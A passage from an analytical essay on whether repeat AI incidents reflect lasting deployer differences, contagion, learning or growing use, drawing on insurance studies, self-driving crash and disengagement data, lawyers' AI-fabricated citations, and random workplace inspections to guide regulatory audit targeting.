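The baseline *a* has also dropped out, so the test works even if deployers have different baselines and contagion is also present. With about 35 deployers that each had two incidents, the test would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting contagion of this strength. Deployers with one incident also help, since that incident has a 1/2 chance of falling in year two without contagion and a 2/3 chance with it. An analyst with exact dates can use them instead of years. *Joint Distributions of Time Intervals for the Occurrence of Successive Accidents* (Bates,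 1955) discusses how to test an even spread of dates against the exponential curve that this kind of contagion produces.

### Growing use can produce identical histories

The test assumes that use stays constant, which is rarely true of AI. Suppose a deployer's risk per query never changes, but its use doubles every year. Two-thirds of its queries over two years then fall in the second year, so each incident has a 2/3 chance of falling in that year. For two incidents, the chances are again 1/9 that both fall in the first year, 4/9 that one falls in each year, and 4/9 that both fall in the second.

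The agreement extends to every possible history, and the forecasting formula for lasting differences shows why.

1. Let deployers' rates per unit of use follow a gamma curve with shape *r* = a/b and scale 1. The mean rate *m* is then equal to *r*. Let each deployer's total use up to time *t* be e^(bt) − 1, so that its use grows as e^(bt).
2. After *k* incidents, the forecast per unit of use is (r + k) divided by r/m plus the use so far. Here that is (r + k)/(1 + e^(bt) − 1), or (r + k)/e^(bt).
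3. At time *t*, the deployer's use is running at b e^(bt) units a year. Multiplying this by the forecast gives b(r + k), which equals a + bk.

This is the contagion model's rate. An observer who cannot see use should therefore expect the next incident at the same rate under both models, at any time and after any history. Both models then give each history the same probability, so no test that uses only dates can separate them, however many deployers the database covers. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is ln 2, a deployer with one incident in its first year has a rate of 1.19 a year at the end of that year under either model.

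The two models still predict different effects from prevention. Under contagion, stopping an incident on the first day would also stop an average of three more over the two years, but it would stop no others if growing use is the explanation.

AI use can grow this fast. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025. If a deployer's use triples from one year to the next and its risk per conversation stays the same, the chance that two incidents both fall in the second year is 9/16. A rising chance that incidents are reported has the same effect, so an analyst could also mistake growing press interest for contagion.

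Constant use removes this problem, but lasting differences and contagion can still produce the same pattern of incidents. Pfeifer's *Pólya-Lundberg Process* describes a process in which each event raises the rate and time without events lowers it. The same process arises if each deployer's rate is fixed and the rates follow a gamma distribution across deployers. After *k* incidents in *T* years, the process's rate equals the forecast, (r + k)/(r/m + T). This is the rate an observer should expect if deployers have lasting differences, but under this particular kind of contagion it is the deployer's actual rate, as changed by its incidents. *A class of non-identifiable stochastic models* (1977) shows more generally that if events fall at effectively random times, each history looks like a Poisson process with its own rate.

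This second coincidence matters less in practice because it requires the effect of past incidents to weaken at exactly the rate at which an observer would revise a forecast, and no known mechanism would cause that. Growing use is common and doesn't require such an exact match.

### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to measure use. Bates and Neyman's result does not require equal categories, so the analyst can replace years with amounts of use. If a deployer answered 1 million queries in year one and 3 million in year two, and its risk per query was constant, each of its incidents should have a 3/4 chance of falling in year two. If 35 such deployers had two incidents each, about 52 of the 70 incidents should fall in year two. A much higher number would suggest contagion, and a much lower one learning, provided that the chance of an incident being reported had not changed.

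Without such data, the analyst can look for effects that fade quickly. Use tends to grow smoothly over months, while the added risk after a publicised attack might halve in three weeks. If two incidents fall at random in two years, they are within 30 days of each other 8% of the time. If use doubles every year, this rises only to 9%. But if the baseline is 0.5 incidents a year and each incident causes an average of 0.5 more, with an effect that halves every three weeks, about a third of the pairs would be within 30 days of each other. Smooth growth cannot explain so many close pairs, but a faulty update could if it caused several incidents before it was removed.

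Comparing similar deployers helps account for shared causes, such as a model update. If two law firms use the same model for the same work and only one has an incident, the second firm's risk indicates what the first's might have been without the incident. An update that affects both firms will raise the risk at both. The comparison fails if the firm with the incident was also growing faster, or if attackers who learned a method there moved on to the second firm. In the latter case, the second firm's risk would also rise, which would hide the contagion.

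The strongest evidence would come from an outside event that changes the risk of an incident for only some deployers, for reasons unrelated to their own safety. Suppose a developer sends a faulty update to 500 of its 1,000 business customers, chosen at random, and withdraws it after a week. During that week, those 500 have 100 more incidents than the other 500. Over the next six months, the other 500 have 200 incidents.

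- If the affected 500 also have about 200, the extra incidents had no detectable effect on later ones.
- If they have 250, each extra incident caused an average of 0.5 more.
- If they have 170, each extra incident prevented an average of 0.3, which suggests learning, although a difference of 30 could still be luck.

This comparison works even if nobody measures use, because random assignment makes growth in use similar in the two groups. But the update must affect later risk only through the incidents it causes. If some deployers noticed the fault and added checks without having had an incident, the comparison would overstate how much deployers learn from incidents.

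### A precedent from car insurance

Economists have used these ideas to test whether drivers become more careful when a claim raises their premium. This closely parallels learning, because a claim should make the next one less likely. Lasting differences between drivers can hide the effect, as they can among airlines. *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance* (Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, 2005) describes the French system, in which each claim raises the premium by 25% and each claim-free year lowers it by 5%.

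They model a driver's claim rate as λ × β^N × ψ(t), with an adjustment for known characteristics such as age. Here λ is the driver's own lasting risk, N is the number of past claims, and ψ(t) is a pattern over time that all drivers share. If β is 1, past claims have no effect. If it is below 1, each claim makes the next less likely. A value above 1 would mean contagion, with each claim making the next more likely.

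We can use drivers with one claim to separate β from the shared pattern. If β is 1, their claim dates trace that pattern directly, and two claims by one driver are two independent draws from it. Suppose 40% of drivers with exactly one claim in the year had it by the end of June. Then 16% (0.4 squared) of drivers with exactly two should have had both by then. A clear departure from 16% suggests that the first claim affected the second. But this test would completely miss contagion of the a + bk kind, because that model also makes the dates independent draws from one shared curve.

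Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet applied tests of this kind to 79,684 French contracts and could not reject β = 1. This is weak evidence that drivers ignored the higher premiums, because only 287 of the contracts had two or more claims in the year.

A later study, *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008), used a more informative set of rules. It analysed 123,169 Dutch contracts with 23,396 at-fault claims. The insurer placed drivers in twenty classes, with the lowest premiums in class 20. A second claim in a year would at least double the next premium for a driver in class 20, but would change nothing for a driver in one of the bottom classes, whose premium was already at its maximum. A first claim therefore strengthened the incentive to avoid another for drivers in high classes and weakened it for drivers in low classes.

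This reversal helps rule out other explanations. If drivers learned from an accident or became afraid of having another, their risk should fall in every class. The researchers calculated each driver's financial incentive and found that claims were significantly less frequent when the incentive was stronger. Their simpler tests compared only the timing of first and second claims, and most were not significant because few drivers, even in this large sample, had two claims in a year.

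Two problems weaken the main result. The first is that it depends on a driver's underlying risk staying constant within the contract year, but drivers with exactly one claim tended to have it later in the year than they would if their risk were constant. The second problem is that drivers choose whether to claim. The insurer let them withdraw a claim within six months to avoid the higher premium, and they withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims. The researchers left the withdrawn claims out of the main analysis, but concluded that at least part of the effect came from drivers claiming less often rather than driving more carefully. A penalty for repeat AI incidents could likewise reduce reports without reducing harm.

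Some insurers record only each customer's total number of claims. Abbring and colleagues show that these totals can still be informative if customers have been driving for different lengths of time. Suppose 80% of deployers with one year of records have had no incident, compared with 68% of those with two years. If no deployer's risk changes, the share of the two-year group with incidents in exactly one of the two years must be 2 × (0.80 − 0.68), or 24%. The test also assumes that newer and older deployers have the same mix of risks. Companies that adopted AI early probably differ from those that adopted it last year, so a share other than 24% would prove little.

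### Why a separate baseline for each deployer is not enough

Many researchers would start with a regression instead. Heckman sets out the basic form, in which the chance of an event depends on a person's baseline, or intercept, plus an effect of past events. If the analyst gives everyone the same baseline, lasting differences between people appear as an effect of past events. Giving each person a separate baseline removes this error but creates another when the records are short.

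The urns show how large both errors can be. Suppose an analyst has twelve monthly records for each of thousands of deployers and estimates how much an incident changes the chance of another the next month. In the first row of the table, half the deployers have one red ball in fifty, half have nine in fifty, and incidents have no effect. In the second row, all deployers are alike, and each has a 10% chance of an incident in a normal month and a 16.7% chance in the month after an incident.

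| Process | True effect (percentage points) | Estimate with one shared baseline | Estimate with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences only | 0 | +7.1 | −9.1 |
| Contagion only | +6.7 | +6.7 | −3.1 |

The shared baseline produces false contagion in the first row. The separate baselines produce false learning in both rows, even when incidents do cause more incidents. This happens because, as with the airlines, each incident raises the deployer's own average, so its other months look better by comparison.

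When incidents have no effect, the error from estimating each deployer's baseline is −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons between consecutive records for each deployer. Its size is 25 percentage points with five yearly records but less than one point with ten years of monthly records. Adding more deployers doesn't reduce it. Comparing deployers with the same total avoids the error because it doesn't require estimating their baselines.

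Standard statistical tests can also fail to separate the two explanations. In *Robust tests for time-invariant individual heterogeneity versus dynamic state dependence*, Zincenko, Sosa-Escudero and Montes-Rojas (2014) show that a common test for lasting differences also gives a positive result when only state dependence is present, and vice versa. They derive adjusted tests that still work when a small amount of the other cause is present. But they designed these tests for continuous outcomes, such as economic growth, so the tests may not suit incidents that happen once in several years.

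### Histories that began before the data

Most databases start after some deployers have already had incidents. Suppose two deployers follow the contagion model with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = ln 2, but one had three incidents before the database opened. On the database's first day, that deployer's rate is 2.6 incidents a year and the other's is 0.5. An analyst who assumed that neither had earlier incidents would see a lasting fivefold difference between two deployers that started out alike. Rockhold and Kilpatrick make this assumption in their models and explain that earlier records are usually unavailable.

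The two-year test avoids this trap as long as the risk added by earlier incidents lasts, because it then only raises the baseline, which drops out. If the added risk fades, the test fails, because a deployer that enters the database just after an incident has a rate that starts high and falls, which looks like learning. This is a serious danger if the analyst starts following each deployer only after its first recorded incident.

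In *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, Torgovitsky (2019) handles missing history by taking the first recorded outcome as given and explaining only the later ones. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly take each deployer's first recorded month as given. The analyst would then not need to explain what led to that month's outcome, but could not recover the effects of incidents from before the records begin.

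### Risks that drift

Using separate baselines also means assuming that each deployer's risk stays the same over time. Heckman's data on married women's employment contradicted this kind of assumption, because the unmeasured influences on whether a woman worked were less alike the further apart in time he compared them.

Abbring and colleagues suggest comparing histories that have the same number of incidents in a different order. If 1 is a period with an incident and 0 is a period without one, the histories 1000 and 0001 are equally likely when risk is constant. Comparing 0011 with 0101 adds information about clustering. For each comparison, the table gives the ratio of the two histories' probabilities, using monthly urns in which the chance of an incident starts at or averages 10%.

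| Process | 0011 relative to 0101 | 1000 relative to 0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences (one or nine red balls) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contagion that lasts (four red balls added) | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| No effect, but use doubles every year | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| Contagion that lasts one month | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Drifting risk (one or nine red balls, with a 10% chance of switching each month) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
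| Learning that lasts (two red balls removed) | 0.96 | 1.13 |

Lasting contagion and growing use are nearly indistinguishable here, as we would expect from their equivalence. Brief contagion and drifting risk both make incidents cluster without making them more common later. Brief contagion produces much stronger clustering in this example, but only because of the numbers chosen. A risk that rose sharply for a month and then fell could produce equally strong clustering.

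In *Does Unemployment Cause Future Unemployment?*, Heckman and Borjas (1980) distinguish four kinds of state dependence. For AI incidents, the chance of another could depend on whether the deployer has just had one, how many it has had, how long ago the last one was, or how long the earlier gaps between incidents were. A test for the effect of the total number of past incidents can miss an effect that lasts only a few weeks.

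Torgovitsky shows how little an analyst can prove from the data without assuming anything about drift. Suppose a deployer has incidents in March and April. Nobody can observe whether the April incident would have happened without the March one. There is no contagion if it would have happened for every such deployer, and contagion explains all the repeats if it would have happened for none. Any set of histories is compatible with both possibilities, so an analyst must add an assumption to choose between them.

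A modest assumption can still produce a useful estimate. Torgovitsky studied employment among American men with a high-school education from 2011 to 2013. He assumed a form of stability over time, without specifying how the men differed, and estimated that state dependence explained at least 30% to 40% of the persistence in unemployment over four months. A similar range for AI incidents would be more credible than a precise figure that assumed each deployer's risk was fixed.

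### A practical order for the tests

The cheapest tests should come first, because their results determine which data are worth collecting next.

1. Put each deployer's incidents in order of event date, and record when it started and stopped using the system. Group incidents that came from the same fault, since they may be a single bout.
2. Compare the totals with the Poisson benchmark, adjusted for use where possible. If they match, the data give no reason to prefer either explanation, although small counts may hide real differences.
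3. Compare deployers' counts in two separate periods. A correlation near zero favours bouts or luck. A clear positive correlation leaves lasting differences, contagion and persistent gaps in use or reporting.
4. Among deployers with the same total, compare the dates with the amount of use. If use is unknown, calculate how fast it would have to grow to explain the result. A required growth of 20% a year is easy to believe, while a tenfold rise at a mature company is not.
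5. Count the pairs of incidents that are close together in time, then check whether comparison deployers had more incidents in the same weeks. If they did, look for a shared cause, such as a model update, before concluding that one incident caused another.
6. Look for an outside shock, such as a staged update or a rule that applied to only some deployers, and compare later incidents in the two groups.

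If the data support only the first three steps, an analyst can forecast which deployers will have more recorded incidents but cannot say how many later incidents would be avoided by preventing one. The fourth and fifth steps can make contagion or learning more plausible. Only the sixth comes close to observing the effect directly, and it needs enough incidents in both groups to distinguish a real difference from chance.

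## What the available AI data show

Self-driving cars have the best data for these tests, because companies must report events and some also publish or report their mileage. Courts name lawyers who file citations invented by AI and record any penalty, but nobody knows how often these lawyers use AI. A full test must estimate lasting differences between deployers together with the effect of past incidents, and none of the studies below does both.

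### Disengagements in California

Companies that test self-driving cars in California with a safety driver must report every disengagement, which is when the technology fails or the driver has to take control to keep the car safe. A disengagement need not involve harm, so it is not an incident, but the companies report its date, the car involved and each car's monthly mileage. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed these reports for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. The last column of the table shows how the 479 disengagements would be distributed if they were proportional to mileage.

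| Company | Cars | Miles (thousands) | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Expected if rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | 304 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | 143 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | 21 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | 11 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but at seven times the rate. Chance is not a plausible explanation for 58 disengagements when 11 were expected, so the companies differed in more than mileage. Location does not obviously explain the gap either, because Cruise and Zoox both tested in San Francisco and Zoox's rate was five times Cruise's. Company policy might explain some of it, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that lets the car continue.

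Hong and colleagues modelled each company separately. In their model, a car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is its mileage that day multiplied by a baseline rate, which can change over time but is the same for every car in the fleet. They fitted this rate with three standard curves from software reliability research and with a more flexible one that can bend several times.

They then tested whether some cars in the same fleet were persistently worse than others by giving each car its own multiplier, drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. This is Greenwood and Yule's model with cars in place of shell workers. The estimated variance of the multipliers was 0.02 at Zoox and practically zero at the other three companies, and none of the estimates was statistically significant.

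Cars that run the same software should behave alike, so this result is not surprising. It is also evidence against strong contagion within a single car, which would have made the cars' totals unequal too. However, the test could have missed moderate effects, since Cruise's 304 cars had only 154 disengagements in total. It also could not detect contagion across a fleet. If a hurried repair made every car worse, the shared baseline would rise, and in the model this would look like an ordinary change over time.

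The baseline disengagement rate fell at three of the four companies. Waymo's went from about 0.1 per 1,000 miles to 0.05, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's starting figure is unreliable, because all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

These trends are evidence that companies changed over time. They also weaken the idea that differences between companies are fixed, since Cruise started at about twice Waymo's rate and ended at the same rate. But they do not show that the companies learned from disengagements. The model has no term for past events, so planned upgrades, easier routes or more relaxed safety drivers could also explain the fall.

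An analyst could extend the model by adding each fleet's recent disengagements and testing whether they predict a higher or lower rate per mile. With each manufacturer's collision times and its mileage for the same period, researchers could study actual harm in the same way. For other AI systems, the main obstacle is that companies keep most reliability records confidential. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a public repository intended to help with this, but it isn't evidence for any of the explanations until someone does this kind of analysis.

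### Waymo's crashes in four cities

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studies how an insurer should set prices for a self-driving service entering a new city. It uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA, which occurred between June 2025 and April 2026 over an estimated 116 million miles.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Adjusted rate |
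|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | |

Each city's adjusted rate is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate, as in the forecasting formula for lasting differences. The weight on the city's own rate is 46% for Phoenix, which has the most miles, and 12% for Austin.

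Before adjustment, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3.5 times its rate in Phoenix. If two companies had run identical cars, one only in Austin and the other only in Phoenix, a regulator might have mistaken this gap for a difference in how careful the companies were. This supports Webb's point about unequal conditions among pilots. A fair comparison of operators must therefore compare them in the same city, and preferably on the same kinds of road.

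Some of the gap may come from the mileage estimates. Jang used Waymo's published totals and assumed that each city's share of recent driving equalled its share of all driving up to the end of 2025. A city where the service had recently expanded would have a larger share of recent driving than that. If Austin accounted for 12.6% of recent miles instead of the assumed 6.3%, its rate would be about 5 per million, slightly below average.

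The study's estimates for different software versions look less reliable. Version 10 of Waymo's fifth-generation system, which dominates the data, appears to have about 14 times the crash rate of version 9. A real difference that large is hard to believe. Jang's mileage estimates break down Waymo's driving by city, and if the model gave each version similar mileage, the version that did most of the driving would seem the most dangerous even if it were as safe as the others.

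The forecasts for new cities are another reason for doubt. The median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, well below the lowest rate among the four cities Waymo already served. The uncertainty ranges are also very wide. Miami's, for example, runs from 0.05 to 11.3.

This study gives useful evidence about differences between places, but little about whether Waymo improved and none about how it compares with other operators. It also does not test for contagion, because the model assumes that one crash has no effect on the next.

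### Federal crash reports across operators

NHTSA's crash reports cover many more companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), another study by the same author, combined all the reports on automated driving systems from 2021 to August 2026. The 3,773 filings included 2,450 separate crashes that met the study's criteria, such as occurring on a public road with the driving system engaged.

Much of the reduction came from duplicates. Of the reports, 437 were earlier versions of ones that companies later updated, and another 363 described a crash that a different report already covered. Two companies often reported the same event. The records include 149 groups of such reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and the transport company Transdev. An analyst who counted each report as a separate incident would mistake many duplicates for repeat incidents.

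Companies also described driverless operation differently. Waymo entered "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who counts only "none" finds 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Counting both entries gives 576 crashes and lowers Waymo's share to 79%.

Neither share measures Waymo's relative risk, because only a few operators publish their mileage. Waymo had an estimated 5.6 crashes per million miles in four cities, but most of its competitors have no comparable figure. Jang cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Because the study compares Waymo with human drivers, it doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than other operators, or whether one of its crashes affects the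 next.

Counting only severe crashes would still leave some differences in company practice. Tow trucks removed only the self-driving car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the self-driving car was usually the one that had been hit. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. An operator with a cautious recovery policy would therefore appear to have more severe crashes if towing were used to measure severity.

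About two-thirds of the 2,450 crashes happened after the start of 2025. Contagion could produce this rise, but so could growth in driving. Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to Jang's pricing study. Without dated mileage for each operator, we cannot use the federal reports to separate these explanations, or to tell whether operators learn from crashes or differ lastingly in risk.

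### Lawyers who repeat fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that do not exist. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many of these cases involve members of the public, who are not deployers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers.

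Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database does not track false citations that courts missed, or the use of AI in filings without errors. A lawyer with one recorded case may have filed five AI-assisted briefs or five hundred, so researchers cannot calculate an incident rate from the database alone. Some entries also seem to be later decisions in a case already listed, so a second entry may not mean a second false filing.

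Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* provides the clearest count of repeat filers. It examined 114 US cases involving lawyers between June 2023 and early October 2025. Five lawyers, all working alone or in small firms, were involved in more than one case. Four had two cases each, and one had four in 30 days. Together they accounted for 12 of the 114 cases, and 7 of those 12 were repeats.

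These cases are much less concentrated than the incidents in the SEC sample. One reason is that each deployer is a lawyer or law firm, and 90% of the firms had 25 or fewer lawyers. The cases look more concentrated by developer, though only 34 identified an AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT.

Even so, five repeat filers are far more than the Poisson benchmark predicts. If 114 cases fell at random among *N* equally risky lawyers, about 114²/(2*N*) lawyers would have two. If 100,000 lawyers used AI, the expected number would be less than 0.1. We would expect five by chance only if about 1,300 lawyers in the entire country used AI. Lasting carelessness, heavier use of AI, contagion and closer scrutiny could each explain the excess.

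At most 7 of the 114 recorded cases can have resulted from an earlier recorded case by the same lawyer. This limit doesn't cover the effect of false citations that nobody noticed, which might have encouraged a lawyer to keep relying on AI.

The lawyer with four cases in 30 days may have submitted all four false filings before any court objected, in which case no penalty for the first could have prevented the others. Pfefferkorn's count may also miss repeats that came later. Vaquill counts only 18 US cases involving lawyers before 2025, so most lawyers in the sample had less than a year in which to repeat.

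### Whether sanctions prevent repeats

A fine does not always stop a lawyer from filing fake citations again. A federal judge fined a New Jersey lawyer $5,000 in April 2026, after an earlier fine of $2,500 for fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI*. The lawyer told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was short of time, so he wrote the document with one chatbot and asked another to check the citations. Opposing counsel found six false citations. If he added the second chatbot because of the first fine, the fine changed how he worked but did not solve the problem.

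Judging whether sanctions usually work would require comparing lawyers who received them with similar lawyers who did not. Pfefferkorn did not compare repeat rates by penalty. About 5% of the lawyers in that sample had a recorded repeat, which is probably far more than the share of all lawyers who have had a first case. But sanctions could still have helped. If these lawyers were unusually careless, perhaps 10% would have repeated without any penalty.

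Most cases led to neither a monetary sanction nor a disciplinary referral, so they can serve as a comparison group. Langham (2026) counted 524 US cases in 2025, including those of people representing themselves, with 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals, so at least 70% had neither. In 2026 up to late July, there were 668 cases with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals, so at least 88% had neither.

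A simple comparison of repeat rates could still mislead, because judges are likely to impose heavier penalties for worse conduct, and lawyers who behave worse may be more likely to repeat anyway. Courts that assign cases at random could provide a fairer test, since lawyers who appear before strict judges should resemble those who appear before lenient ones. A lower repeat rate among lawyers who faced strict judges would then suggest that sanctions help prevent repeat incidents, as long as both groups faced similar scrutiny afterwards.

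Courts increased sanctions after finding that lighter measures had not deterred false filings, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). But continued growth in the total number of false filings shows little about whether sanctioned lawyers learned. About 94% of cases in Pfefferkorn's sample were a lawyer's first, so the total could rise even if no sanctioned lawyer repeated the offense.

Repeat incidents are harder to interpret because a first incident brings closer scrutiny. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new accusation against Gordon Rees, a large US law firm that courts had already admonished over AI hallucinations. According to the article, opposing counsel will suspect AI after a first case whenever something in a filing looks wrong.

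Suppose a lawyer files ten briefs with false citations a year, and opponents catch one. After a sanction, the lawyer checks more carefully and files only five, but opponents now examine every citation and catch two. Recorded incidents have doubled, although the actual number has halved. A large firm's record is even harder to interpret, because the second case may come from a lawyer who had nothing to do with the first.

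Sanctions can also reduce repeats by keeping lawyers out of cases, without teaching anyone to check citations. AEI, a US think tank, recounts that a Massachusetts judge refused to let a Florida lawyer from the firm Morgan & Morgan appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him over eight invented cases. The lawyer in Pfefferkorn's sample with four cases had reportedly begun to close his practice and give up his licence. As with Cruise, recorded incidents would then end because the activity had ended.

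### Why cases declined in 2026

The database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a 19% fall from the first quarter to the third. It had only 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible for the decline.

Evidence on whether newer models invent fewer citations is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version from mid-2024. However, GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so this result does not rule out an improvement in the models that lawyers used in 2026.

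Late entries explain part of the apparent decline. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November but contained only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions date from earlier periods. The latest counts will probably rise further.

If the decline is real, it probably isn't mostly because sanctioned lawyers learned from their mistakes. Repeats made up about 6% of cases in Pfefferkorn's sample. If the share was similar across the database in early 2026, eliminating every repeat would have cut the total by about 6%, less than a third of the recorded fall. The rest would have to come from fewer first cases, whether because models improved, lawyers learned from other people's mistakes, or courts missed more false citations.

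## What each explanation implies for targeting oversight

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 AI deployers and can audit ten a year. Its auditors read each deployer's test reports, check how staff review the system's output, and order changes. Which ten it should audit depends on why incidents repeat, which is not yet clear from the AI data.

### If some deployers are lastingly riskier

The audits should then go where the regulator expects the most harm next year, which is not always where the most harm occurred last year. Suppose ten of the 100 deployers let their AI answer customers with no human review and average two incidents a year, while the other 90 average half an incident. All use AI the same amount, and an audit halves a deployer's later incidents. Without audits, they should have 65 incidents in total next year.

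| How the regulator chooses ten deployers | Incidents prevented next year |
|---|---|
| At random | 3 |
| Most incidents last year | 6 |
| No human review | 10 |

Choosing deployers to audit by last year's incidents works only moderately well, because about four of the ten risky deployers happened to have one incident or none. About half the audits go to ordinary deployers that happened to have more incidents than usual. A regulator could also ask all 100 deployers how they review their output, then combine the answers with their incident records to forecast future incidents.

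If some deployers use AI much more than others, the one with the highest incident rate may not be the one that causes the most harm. Suppose a large deployer has 10 incidents a month, and a small one has 4 but a rate per query four times as high. Halving the rate would prevent five incidents a month at the large deployer and two at the small one. The large deployer is therefore the better one to audit, even though the small one is more dangerous to each user and may deserve a penalty more.

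### If incidents cause more incidents

Preventing an incident is worth more under contagion. In the linear model, where each incident permanently adds *b* to a deployer's annual rate, an incident leads to an average of e^(bT) − 1 more over the next *T* years. If *b* is ln 2, an audit that prevents one incident at the start of the year prevents an average of two incidents by the end of it, compared with one under pure heterogeneity.

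The regulator should also keep some audits in reserve for deployers that have just had an incident, much as police protect recently burgled homes. How quickly the regulator must act depends on how long the risk added by an incident lasts. The table assumes that an audit removes all the risk added by an incident and any further incidents it causes. In the last column, each incident directly causes an average of 0.5 more, and the risk it adds halves every three weeks.

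| Delay before the audit | Further incidents prevented that year, if added risk lasts (*b* = ln 2) | Further incidents prevented, if added risk fades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six weeks | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Six months | 0.59 | 0.05 |

If the risk fades this quickly, an annual audit plan would miss nearly all of the benefit of responding to incidents. But 100 deployers with a combined 65 incidents a year average more than one a week, so ten audits cannot cover every incident. A phone call soon after an incident to confirm that the deployer has blocked the attacker's method may be more useful than a thorough audit three months later.

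### If deployers learn

A deployer that has just fixed a fault may now be safer than others that still have it. Suppose 100 deployers run similar chatbots, each with a 10% chance of an incident each month, and one responds to an incident with a fix that lowers its chance to 6.25%. If the regulator describes the fix to the other 99 and they all adopt it, they will have about 3.7 fewer incidents a month. If only one in five adopts it, the reduction is about 0.7 a month, still roughly twenty times the first deployer's own improvement.

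A standing penalty, such as extra audits for five years after any incident, would be misdirected here because the deployer has already fixed the problem. However, deployers may make such fixes only because they fear a penalty. The regulator could keep the penalty but end it once the deployer shows that the fix works.

### If reporting is uneven

The regulator should first find out what the records leave out. If an auditor finds ten incidents in the logs of a deployer that had reported two, only 20% of that deployer's incidents were reaching the regulator. Auditing randomly chosen deployers works best, because audits prompted by reports rarely reach deployers that report nothing.

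A regulator that doesn't know which explanation matters most could assign six of every ten audits to the deployers with the highest forecast harm, reserve two for deployers with recent incidents, and assign two at random. This split is a guess, but over several years the random audits would show how complete incident reports are and whether the forecasts had missed dangerous deployers.

### Evidence from random workplace inspections

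The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) faces the same choice on a much larger scale. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

Inspectors often go where accidents have just happened, so it is hard to tell whether inspections help. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that these workplaces often have continuing problems, which can make inspections look harmful. But regression to the mean can make useless inspections look effective.

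California's safety agency avoided both problems by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often order companies to keep fuller logs.

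The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they matched each inspected workplace with another of similar size in the same industry and region. Because this comparison was not fully random, a review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate.

A federal programme allowed a stronger test. Each year OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and where a local office could not visit them all, software randomly chose which ones it would inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

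The simpler comparison, between workplaces that the software chose and those it did not, shows a fall of only about 3.5%, which is barely statistically significant. This is smaller than the 9% estimate partly because inspections often did not follow the draw. Johnson and colleagues report that by the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others. The 9% estimate is meant to correct for this.

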